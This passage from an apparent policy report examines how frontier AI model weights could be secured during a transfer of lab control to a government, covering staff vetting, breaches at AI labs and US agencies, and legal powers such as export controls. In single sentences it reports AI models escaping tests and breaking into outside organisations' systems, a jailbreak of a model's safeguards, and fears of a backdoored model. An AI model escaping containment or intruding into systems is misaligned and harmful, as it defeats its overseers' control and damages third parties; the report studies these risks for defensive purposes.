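The number who cannot be cleared at all may be larger, since normally only US citizens can hold a clearance. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are citizens, so the figure does not show how many of its vetted group a lab would lose. If 60 of the 200 could not be cleared, the lab would have to redesign their work so that they no longer had access to the weights, or find 60 replacements and wait another eight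 months.

Vetting also takes specialists whom labs are struggling to hire. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports 33 recruitments for insider-threat work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine (*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026, citing the data firm Revelio Labs). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes where the two companies are looking. Huxiu adds that about 90 percent of companies disregard the risk of a foreign intelligence service compromising an executive. In a transfer, these companies would disregard the same risk among the incoming managers.

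### Whether vetting catches spies

There is little public evidence that vetting stops spies. The council reports that continuous vetting keeps turning up useful new information, but does not say how many of these alerts concerned espionage. Even a count of caught spies would not show how well vetting works, because it would leave out the spies who passed and the people it deterred.

The NSA vets its staff strictly, but after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, it also began to require two people's approval for high-risk tasks and monitored everyone for unusual behaviour. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders "could pose real threats".

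Spies are also rare, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. If there were one spy among 3,000 employees, a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people would flag about 150 honest employees. Among 200 people, the same check would flag about ten honest ones, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. This is another reason to reduce the number of people with access to the weights before vetting those who keep it.

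### What a lab can finish before the announcement

A lab can reduce access and complete its private checks before anyone announces a transfer. Under California's rules, employees will know about an outside investigation, but the investigation need not point to a change of control. Labs are openly recruiting insider-threat staff. After an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI in October, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' calls for tighter limits on employee access. A lab can now give its staff good reasons for stricter vetting, whether or not it expects a takeover.

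Government clearances are harder to hide. Investigators may talk to friends and former colleagues, and foreign intelligence services would realize that something was planned if 3,000 people at a commercial company filled in clearance forms. Clearing 200 people under a classified contract would attract much less attention. On the figures above, the lab would have to start at least ten months before the announcement, and the contract would have to give those employees real duties that require classified information.

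People who already hold clearances can move quickly. When someone changes organisation within the Pentagon, accepting their existing clearance takes about two days. However, ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop a person's move to a new programme, with no deadline for resolving it. The lab should therefore get any alerts on its key staff resolved before control changes.

Early vetting cannot show how staff will feel about the new controller. The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on notes that disgruntled behaviour at work often precedes some kinds of insider crime, and a takeover can create resentment in someone who passed every check a month earlier. The two-person rule and the monitoring of access to the weights must therefore be working by the day the takeover is announced, even if the wider round of clearances comes later.

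## Recorded breaches at AI companies and at government agencies

Enough detail is public about five breaches at AI companies to compare them with RAND's security levels. Government agencies have a longer record of losses, which matters because many proposals for a state takeover assume that the state would guard a model better than its current owner does.

### Secrets taken by a hacker and by employees

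In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts, obtained private information about the company's technology. *The New York Times*, which first reported the breach in July 2024, wrote that the information came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company has not published how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted.

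If OpenAI was right about the attacker, the breach was an OC2 attack, meaning the work of one capable hacker. A lab at ISL2, the second level of the scale for algorithmic secrets, should stop most such attacks. But OpenAI formed this view without the FBI's help, and a capable intelligence service would try to look like a lone hacker.

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an AI company. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer and Chinese citizen who had moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he took more than two thousand pages, mostly about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres.

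Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. The uploads began in May 2022 and went on for about a year. Google found them around the end of 2023, only after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. While he was in China, a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

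An employee with access falls under OC3, so ISL3 should have stopped him. An egress limit would have made little difference, because two thousand pages of plain text are roughly 6 megabytes, which he could have sent out in 15 hours under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Better monitoring of what left his laptop, or compartments that kept him from files he did not need, would have helped more. In convicting him of espionage, the jury found that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, but the convictions do not establish that the government sent him.

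The third case has not reached trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company told the Associated Press (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026) that it had no indications he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building.

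Detection within two days would be very fast, but the recording may have started earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September. If so, OpenAI took up to a month to notice. There may also have been an earlier warning. The complaint alleges that he asked a workplace software tool where executives and outside partners usually met, and the BBC dated those questions from 17 August, six weeks before anyone looked behind the television. OpenAI presumably had a record of the questions all along, because its staff used the tool at work.

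Nobody has shown that a state was involved. Prosecutors first persuaded the judge to hold the engineer without bail, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November the same judge released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes his release to insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. The defence says investigators have found no new evidence of trade-secret theft either. Prosecutors say their investigation is continuing, and jury selection is due to start on 20 January.

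The case is also hard to place on RAND's scale because the motive is uncertain. An employee acting for himself belongs to OC3, while an agent a state had placed in the company would belong to OC4, and the recorder would look the same in both cases. The SL5 draft addresses both with rooms where microphones are banned and entry is controlled.

The complaint describes meetings in the room about research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with government. Executives preparing a transfer of control, such as a sale or a takeover, would probably meet in a room like this months before most staff knew about it.

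### Entry through contractors and business software

Both of Anthropic's recorded breaches began with other companies' systems. In April 2026, a small private online group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too capable at finding software flaws for general release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the group got in on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the programme that let selected partners use the model.

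Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the failure through several suppliers. The unauthorized users used information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models. That breach followed another at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to AI models and which had allegedly relied on false security credentials from the firm Delve. Anthropic may have had no direct dealings with some of these companies, which is why the SL5 draft would extend security requirements to suppliers' own subcontractors.

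The group could use Mythos Preview but did not get its weights. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it was investigating a report of the access and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from someone else. It has not published how long the group had access, only that use began at launch. The owner can end this kind of access in minutes, unlike access to stolen weights.

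These attackers were amateurs or opportunists, whom SL2 should stop. Their timing is more worrying than their skill, because a new access programme failed on its first day, when contractors and partners were all receiving accounts at once. A transfer of control would create many more new accounts, on more valuable systems.

Anthropic had already leaked information twice the month before through its own mistakes, without anyone breaking in. It revealed Mythos Preview's existence earlier than planned through a badly configured publishing system, and later in March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

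In October a start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the intrusion as a test under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT administration. According to Cathedral, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said the agents never reached source code, customer conversations or model weights.

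The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The claims of hours and days can both be true if Cathedral counted only from when it turned to the business software. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, gains customers if the break-in looks alarming. An unnamed Trump administration official told *The Washington Post* that if a new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind. That probably underrates China, whose intelligence services have much more experience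 than a company a few months old.

A foreign intelligence service could use a lab's salary records to choose which employees to approach, though the lab may regard those records as less important than its research. Job offers and internal complaints would help the service find employees who are short of money or about to leave. A list of such employees would be especially useful during a contested takeover.

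### How the lab cases compare with the security levels

The last column of this table is an inference from the type of attacker, since no company has published its own assessment.

| Case | Who got in | What they obtained | Time to detection | Level that should have sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | A private hacker, OpenAI believed | Staff discussions of AI designs | Not published | ISL2 |
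| Google files, 2022–23 | An engineer | Over 2,000 pages on chips and software | About 19 months | ISL3 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A private online group | Use of the model | Not published | SL2 |
| Anthropic business systems, October 2026 | A start-up's AI agents | Staff data, messages, transcripts | Before Cathedral's report, in part | ISL2 or ISL3 |
| OpenAI meeting room, September 2026 | An engineer, allegedly | Recorded conversations | Two days to a month | ISL3, or ISL4 if a state sent him |

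No one has shown that any of the five cases required the methods of a top-priority state operation. Fewer accounts, closer supervision of contractors, and alerts when an employee uploads many files would probably have prevented most of them, and a lab could put these measures in place within weeks or months. This is a strong reason to complete them before any transfer, even if nobody is willing to wait years for SL5. The cases also add to the doubt about whether labs commonly placed at about SL3 would stop everything SL3 is meant to stop.

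None of the intruders obtained model weights. Labs may already guard weights better than anything else, as the failed attempt on Anthropic's own software suggests. Or the intruders may not have tried to take them, or not needed to. Three of the five cases involve what staff wrote in messages or said in meetings, which an intruder can obtain without accessing the weights.

An insider threat can also come from a lab's own model. The Deep View reports that OpenAI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

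### Losses from the intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have lost some of their most valuable secrets, even though they already work under strict government security standards. The security case for a national project depends on a government's ability to impose such standards.

Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's powers, copied documents from the NSA and gave some of them to journalists in June 2013. The House Intelligence Committee put the number he copied at about 1.5 million, which Snowden disputes, and said the mass downloads had begun about eleven months before the first stories. The NSA then introduced two-person approval and closer monitoring. But when the Pentagon's inspector general checked in 2016, the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people who had privileged access or who could transfer data out of its systems. It had also failed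 to lock some of its server racks consistently. RAND later asked AI labs to take the measures that the NSA had not finished.

In August 2016 the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years. Investigators seized an estimated 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was classified. That is five times the size of the 10-terabyte model in the egress calculations above.

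In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools. How the group got them is not publicly known. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later WannaCry, an attack that used EternalBlue, disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya, a second attack that used the same tool, to the Russian military. The NSA could not recall the tool or restrict who used it, and a lab would face the same problem with stolen weights.

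In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material on the CIA's hacking tools. A CIA employee, Joshua Schulte, had copied the material about a year earlier and was later sentenced to 40 years in prison. The CIA's internal review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide partly because the CIA did not adequately record what users did on the network that held the material.

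The CIA's reviewers found that employees shared administrator passwords, removable storage had no effective controls, and most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments. A lab run this way would not meet SL3. The unit's managers had put building new tools ahead of protecting the ones they had. Managers of a government AI project who believed they were in a race would feel the same pressure, and they might be able to hide the resulting weaknesses for longer because fewer outsiders could inspect the project.

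The agencies learned from these cases, but the same kind of failure recurred. In 2023 investigators found that Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman with a Top Secret clearance, had been posting classified information to an online chat group for more than a year. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit had noticed his suspicious behaviour and deliberately did not report it fully.

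### Break-ins at government networks

Foreign hackers have had their greatest known successes on the US government's unclassified networks. Nevo described the scale of one of these, the SolarWinds attack, to Rodriguez and Harris. Hackers whom investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted a backdoor into updates of a network management program, and about 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The hackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Pentagon, Microsoft and Cisco. A human operator controlled each intrusion.

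The government did not detect the SolarWinds attack. FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, discovered it in December 2020. Nevo says that outsiders still do not know everything the hackers copied, because agencies classify their losses and companies play theirs down. Government agencies and leading technology companies trusted the same supplier, so the attack does not support the idea that government networks are better protected.

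The theft at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran background investigations for most of the government, is more relevant to a transfer of control. The House Oversight Committee reconstructed it in a 2016 report. In March 2014 another agency warned OPM of an intruder in its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and expelled it in a carefully planned operation on 27 May. But the operation missed a second intruder, which had entered on 7 May with a contractor employee's password.

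The second intruder copied background files in July and August, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015, about eleven months after it began. By then the thieves had files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. A state appears to have been behind the theft; US officials blamed China, which denied involvement. OPM's inspector general had warned for years about weak security, and the committee found that a basic measure, requiring a second proof of identity at login, could have made the theft much harder.

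On its first day, a new controller of a lab would probably want to change every password and remove any intruder it could find. OPM did this in the 27 May operation and believed it had succeeded, but a second intruder kept its access.

The theft of the OPM files also shows a risk in vetting. The government's questionnaire asks about debts, drug use, mental health, relatives abroad and past affiliations because these might give a foreign service a hold over someone, so a service that stole the answers could use them for blackmail and recruitment. If all 3,000 people at a lab filled in such forms, whoever stored them would hold a smaller version of the OPM files. The "Private SF-86" in the SL5 draft would make the lab itself responsible for storing them. The forms need as much protection as the weights, but a lab that starts vetting in a hurry may well keep them in an ordinary personnel system,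 like those that Cathedral entered.

### Whether a state would guard the weights better

| Case | Route | What left | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, Snowden | Contractor with administrator's powers | About 1.5 million documents | About 11 months |
| NSA, Martin | Contractor taking material home | An estimated 50 terabytes, partly classified | About 20 years |
| CIA hacking tools | Employee of the unit that made them | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year |
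| OPM | A contractor's password | Files on 21.5 million people | About 11 months |
| SolarWinds | Infected software update | Never fully known | About 14 months |

The government losses in this table are larger than any known loss at an AI company, and most of the breaches lasted about a year. But a direct comparison would be unfair to the government, because it has guarded far more secrets for far longer against highly motivated attackers. Congress and inspectors general also investigate its failures and publish some of their findings, which nobody does routinely for AI companies. The table records only breaches, so it leaves out the secrets that agencies kept.

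In most of these cases, outsiders broke into unclassified networks, while insiders took material from classified ones. One exception was a worm that reached classified US military networks from a flash drive in 2008. Moving the model weights to an isolated government site would therefore probably protect them well against foreign hackers. It would protect them much less against theft by an employee, unless the site also used hardware to restrict copying, which the CIA's hacking unit did not do.

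Nevo illustrated the insider problem to Rodriguez and Harris with an example. Suppose 50 people at a lab can read the full weights, and its chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. During a handover in which an outgoing and an incoming team of 50 both had access, that chance would fall to about 13 percent.

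The figure of 98 percent confidence in each person is almost certainly too low for people who have passed government vetting. About 1.5 million people held Top Secret clearances in 2013. If 2 percent of them had stolen secrets, there would have been 30,000 thieves, and far fewer are known. But very few of the 1.5 million had access to anything worth as much as a frontier model, and some thieves were surely never caught. With 99.9 percent confidence in each person, the risk of a leak is about 5 percent for 50 people and 10 percent for 100. At either level of confidence, a government gains more by giving fewer people access than by replacing company employees with its own.

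Classified networks also have ordinary technical weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said in June 2026 that the Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test. This is partly good news, because agencies run such tests to find flaws before an enemy does. But the systems had been in use with these flaws, and a government would have had to fix them before moving model weights onto those systems.

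The record therefore doesn't justify treating a transfer to the state as a security measure in itself. A government brings advantages, especially counterintelligence, legal powers and experience with guarded buildings. But its agencies were slow to apply their own rules, and the CIA lost its hacking tools from inside the kind of facility that a national project would use. The security of the weights depends on whether particular controls are working on the day the weights arrive.

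### How background investigations moved to the Pentagon

After the OPM theft, the government transferred a sensitive function from one agency to another. This is the closest public precedent for moving control because of a breach, and it took four and a half years.

While OPM was still in charge of background investigations, it tightened its login rules and, in the summer of 2015, took the online questionnaire offline for several weeks to fix a flaw. In January 2016 the White House announced that a new bureau inside OPM would run the investigations and the Defense Department would build and secure the computer systems. In 2019 President Trump ordered the investigations moved to the Defense Department too, and by October of that year nearly 3,000 staff had joined the department's renamed security agency, DCSA.

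| Date | Step | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | OPM about to lose its largest investigation contractor | About 190,000 |
| April 2015 | OPM discovers the theft | Rising |
| January 2016 | Pentagon receives responsibility for new computer systems | Rising |
| April 2018 | Investigations still at OPM | About 725,000 |
| October 2019 | Staff and authority move to DCSA | About 300,000 |
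| Early 2020 | DCSA running the investigations | About 200,000 |

Most of the backlog built up before the move and had a different cause. In September 2014 OPM ended its work with USIS, the company that carried out the largest share of the investigations. USIS had suffered a breach that summer, and it had handled a background check on Snowden in 2011. OPM had no substitute ready, and the remaining competitors could not replace USIS's investigators quickly, so people who needed clearances waited years for the system to recover.

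The backlog was already falling when authority moved in 2019. By then the government had hired more investigators and changed its procedures, for example by replacing some periodic reinvestigations with automatic record checks. The transfer did not visibly interrupt this recovery, which suggests that a government can move a sensitive organisation without halting its work if it prepares for several years and keeps the staff. However, the backlog climbed back to nearly 300,000 in late 2024 before falling again.

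The move's effect on security is harder to judge. No second theft on this scale has become public, but one could have gone undetected, as the OPM theft did for most of a year. The main security benefit was to come from new computer systems, which the Pentagon had planned to finish in 2019. In 2024, nine years after the theft, it was still building them and relying on old OPM systems. GAO found that year that DCSA had selected security controls for its systems from an outdated edition of the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on.

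Staff and authority moved within months of the president's order, but the Pentagon did not build the slowest part on time, despite having money, legal authority and far more security experience than OPM. The engineering standards suggest that a lab's new controller could likewise take charge quickly but would still have to wait for buildings and chips.

A lab would be harder to transfer than OPM's investigations function in some ways. OPM's investigators were already federal employees, and no rival was offering them several times their salary. They also processed files by established methods, whereas a lab changes its software daily. A lab would be easier in other ways, because it has thousands of staff to protect instead of files on 21.5 million people spread across old systems. In both cases, the transfer could not undo an earlier theft. Congress had to fund ten years of identity protection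 for the people affected by the OPM breach, long after control of the function had changed hands.

### Why the record is incomplete

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but nobody has linked either leak to a state. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims deeper foreign penetration of the labs, but it relies largely on sources that outsiders cannot check.

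Known breaches are a biased sample. They became public because prosecutors brought charges, a thief published the material, a journalist found out, or a company such as Cathedral wanted attention. An intelligence service that copied weights for its own government would avoid all four. The CIA's reviewers wrote of the agency's own loss that if a state had taken the tools without publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

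Victims often fail to notice intruders, even ones less careful than state attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its tests. According to The Deep View, Anthropic found this by reviewing more than 141,000 transcripts, and none of the three had detected anything. A foreign intelligence service would not hand over such transcripts.

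The absence of a confirmed theft is less reassuring if such thefts rarely become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a closed frontier model. If one in five thefts becomes public, the lack of any report lowers that estimate only to 44 percent. If four in five become public, the estimate falls to 17 percent. The long delays and accidental discoveries in the government cases make the lower rate of disclosure more plausible.

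A state may also have less need to steal a model than its rivals assume. As Chowdhary notes, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, a product it offered to customers, to attack roughly 30 organisations. But Anthropic can close a customer's account, and customers have no access to the models that a lab keeps for its own use. A state would have the most reason to steal those unreleased models, whose theft a lab also has the least reason to disclose.

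## Law and official practice: how fast control can move and whether security is checked first

A government can gain legal power over a lab much faster than anyone can secure it. In June 2026 a US order forced a leading lab to withdraw two models within hours, whereas closing a lab's unused accounts takes weeks and preparing it for SL5 takes years. Most of the powers a government might use do not require it to check the lab's defences first.

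### What each legal power does and how fast

Regulations under the Defense Production Act normally give a company no more than about three weeks to accept or reject a government order that takes priority over its other work. A lab might be able to refuse such an order for its model weights. A supplier may reject orders for items that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, and labs mostly sell access to their best models, not copies of them. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

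jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at such a lab and foresees another objection. If the Pentagon demanded a version of a model without its built-in refusals, the lab could argue that nobody can compel it to make a product that does not exist yet. jhallard expects the government to win that argument eventually, but thinks resentful staff would take twice as long as usual to deliver the new version.

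Export controls work faster. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so a letter can bar some of a lab's staff from their work.

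A supply-chain designation excludes a company from government contracts on the grounds that it is a security risk. It gives officials no control over the company's models, but the lost business may push the company to accept the government's terms. One of the two statutes that the Pentagon used in 2026 normally gives the company 30 days to respond. In urgent cases, officials may act first and hear the company's response afterwards.

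The government can buy control of a lab only if the owner is willing to sell, but a crisis can quickly make an owner willing. In September 2008, the insurer AIG agreed within days to give the US government a 79.9 percent stake in return for an emergency loan. If the owner refuses, the government needs legal authority to take the property and must pay fair compensation. It can obtain title to land and buildings on the day it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of that compensation, but there is no equally quick general procedure for taking a company's shares or model weights.

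A president might act without clear authority and leave the courts to respond. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and the owners got their mills back. An agency could copy a lab's weights to several sites and brief hundreds of officials on its methods in that time, and no ruling could reliably undo that.

| Power | What the government gains | Time to take effect | Check of the lab's defences |
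|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Priority for its own orders | Up to about three weeks for the company to accept | Not required |
| Export-control letter | A veto over foreigners' access | On receipt | Not required |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclusion of the company from contracts | At once if urgent, otherwise over 30 days | Only of risks that the company poses to government systems |
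| Purchase | Ownership | Days in a crisis, usually months | Not required |
| Taking of land and buildings | Title to the site | On filing and payment into court | Not required |

Sales between companies follow different rules. A foreign buyer of a US lab would face a national security review that can last three months or more. If one US lab bought another, the main legal obstacle would be a competition review, which does not cover the security of the weights.

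### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It then excluded the company as a danger instead of compelling it to cooperate as an essential supplier. On 27 February President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain designation. The announcement became a formal legal designation about a week later, in early March, according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

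The Pentagon moved that fast partly because it did not follow the required procedure, which includes telling Congress what less intrusive measures it had considered. CAIS reports that the Pentagon conceded this lapse in court. Judge Rita Lin in California soon suspended one of the two designations, and on 28 August she ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

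The Pentagon's legal case was about sabotage. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could install a backdoor or a "kill switch", and the appeals court found that officials reasonably feared the company might manipulate Claude's design. The designation set no public condition for protecting the weights from foreign spies. The fear of sabotage also applies to a transfer, because the government would depend on the same engineers. It would need to detect tampering from the first day, even if the weights were already secure against theft.

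### Early access under the June executive order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 offers the government early access to models without a change of ownership. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A May draft had allowed 90 days of early access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

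The order includes the only public security condition on a receiving agency in these 2026 cases. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" protections, including for cybersecurity and against insider risk. The order does not define "appropriate", name a class of attacker or appoint anyone to check. It also gives labs no right they could enforce in court.

"Access" could mean that officials test a model on the lab's own servers, which leaves the weights where they are. It could also mean that the lab sends a copy to a government site, which would then have to be as secure as the lab.

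The order's timetable puts some government hardening first. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise the defence of military, intelligence and civilian systems, and 60 days to finish the framework for access. But an agency can only issue instructions and fix known flaws in 30 days; it can't rebuild a network. The order also doesn't make access conditional on the results.

Agencies met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project produced a government index that lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, 59 days after the order. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the framework, citing exemptions that include the one for classified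 information. It had reached an agreement with the non-profit only the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework may contain strict security requirements that outsiders cannot see. It is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for them, though separate agreements with individual labs could fill in the detail. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days after the president signed it, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means.

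### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, describes a day of tense calls in which officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

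The order arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department threatened prosecution in the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

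The government had asked for a narrower restriction, but Anthropic did not have the technology to apply it. A new controller could face the same problem with security if it ordered strict compartments or a low egress limit at a lab that had built neither. The lab might have to stop work to comply.

The order also affected people the lab may have needed for its defence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that similar controls could cover foreign employees who develop or maintain a lab's infrastructure. Any foreign security engineers who worked on the models would have lost access on the evening of 12 June, with no time to hand over their duties. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but the exemption did not mention Fable 5.

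Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models, computing power for testing and faster reports of misuse. None of these published commitments is about protecting the weights from theft.

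The official reason for lifting the controls was a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaches a forbidden user. The theft of model weights could count, but nothing public indicates that inspectors looked at Anthropic's security.

Commerce could act quickly because few others had to agree. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export-control bureau told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, issued from 2009 to 2014, which say that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and to a pending bill that would give Commerce power over such use. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the controls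 ended before a court could settle the question.

Sometimes the government does not need an order. DW reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because officials asked it to.

| Action in 2026 | Time from decision to effect | Public security condition on the lab | Public security condition on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | About a week | None against theft | None |
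| Executive order on early access | 59 days to a finished framework | Unknown, since the framework is secret | "Appropriate" protection |
| Export controls on two models | Hours | No access for foreigners without a licence | None |
| Withdrawal of those controls | One day | Better safeguards against misuse | None |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Immediate, at OpenAI's launch | Vetted partners only | None |

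These few cases all come from one administration. The government did not take ownership of a lab or publicly move its weights to an official site in any of them. A planned takeover would give officials more time, and they might impose security conditions in secret. The cases support the claim that legal action can outpace hardening much better than the claim that officials would ignore hardening in a full transfer.

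### The rule for classified information

The existing US rule closest to requiring security before a transfer of control covers classified information. A senior official must authorise a computer system before anyone may put such information on it. The agency rates the damage that a security failure would cause and chooses security controls, usually from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on. Assessors then test the controls, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

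Buildings and companies need approval too. An accrediting official has to inspect a SCIF before anyone may use it. A private company needs a facility clearance. An agency has to sponsor the company, and investigators examine its owners, foreign ties and senior managers. A lab would need all these approvals, as well as cleared staff, before it could hold classified weights.

Officials can relax this rule in several ways. The authorising official accepts a level of risk but does not certify that the system would stop a particular class of attacker, so two officials may approve very different levels of protection. Under Pentagon rules, a system with serious unresolved weaknesses may still operate if the mission depends on it and a chief information officer agrees, though a review normally follows within six months. A company can get an interim facility clearance while the investigation continues.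 The head of an intelligence agency can waive SCIF requirements for a documented mission need, and agencies can accredit temporary facilities to lighter standards.

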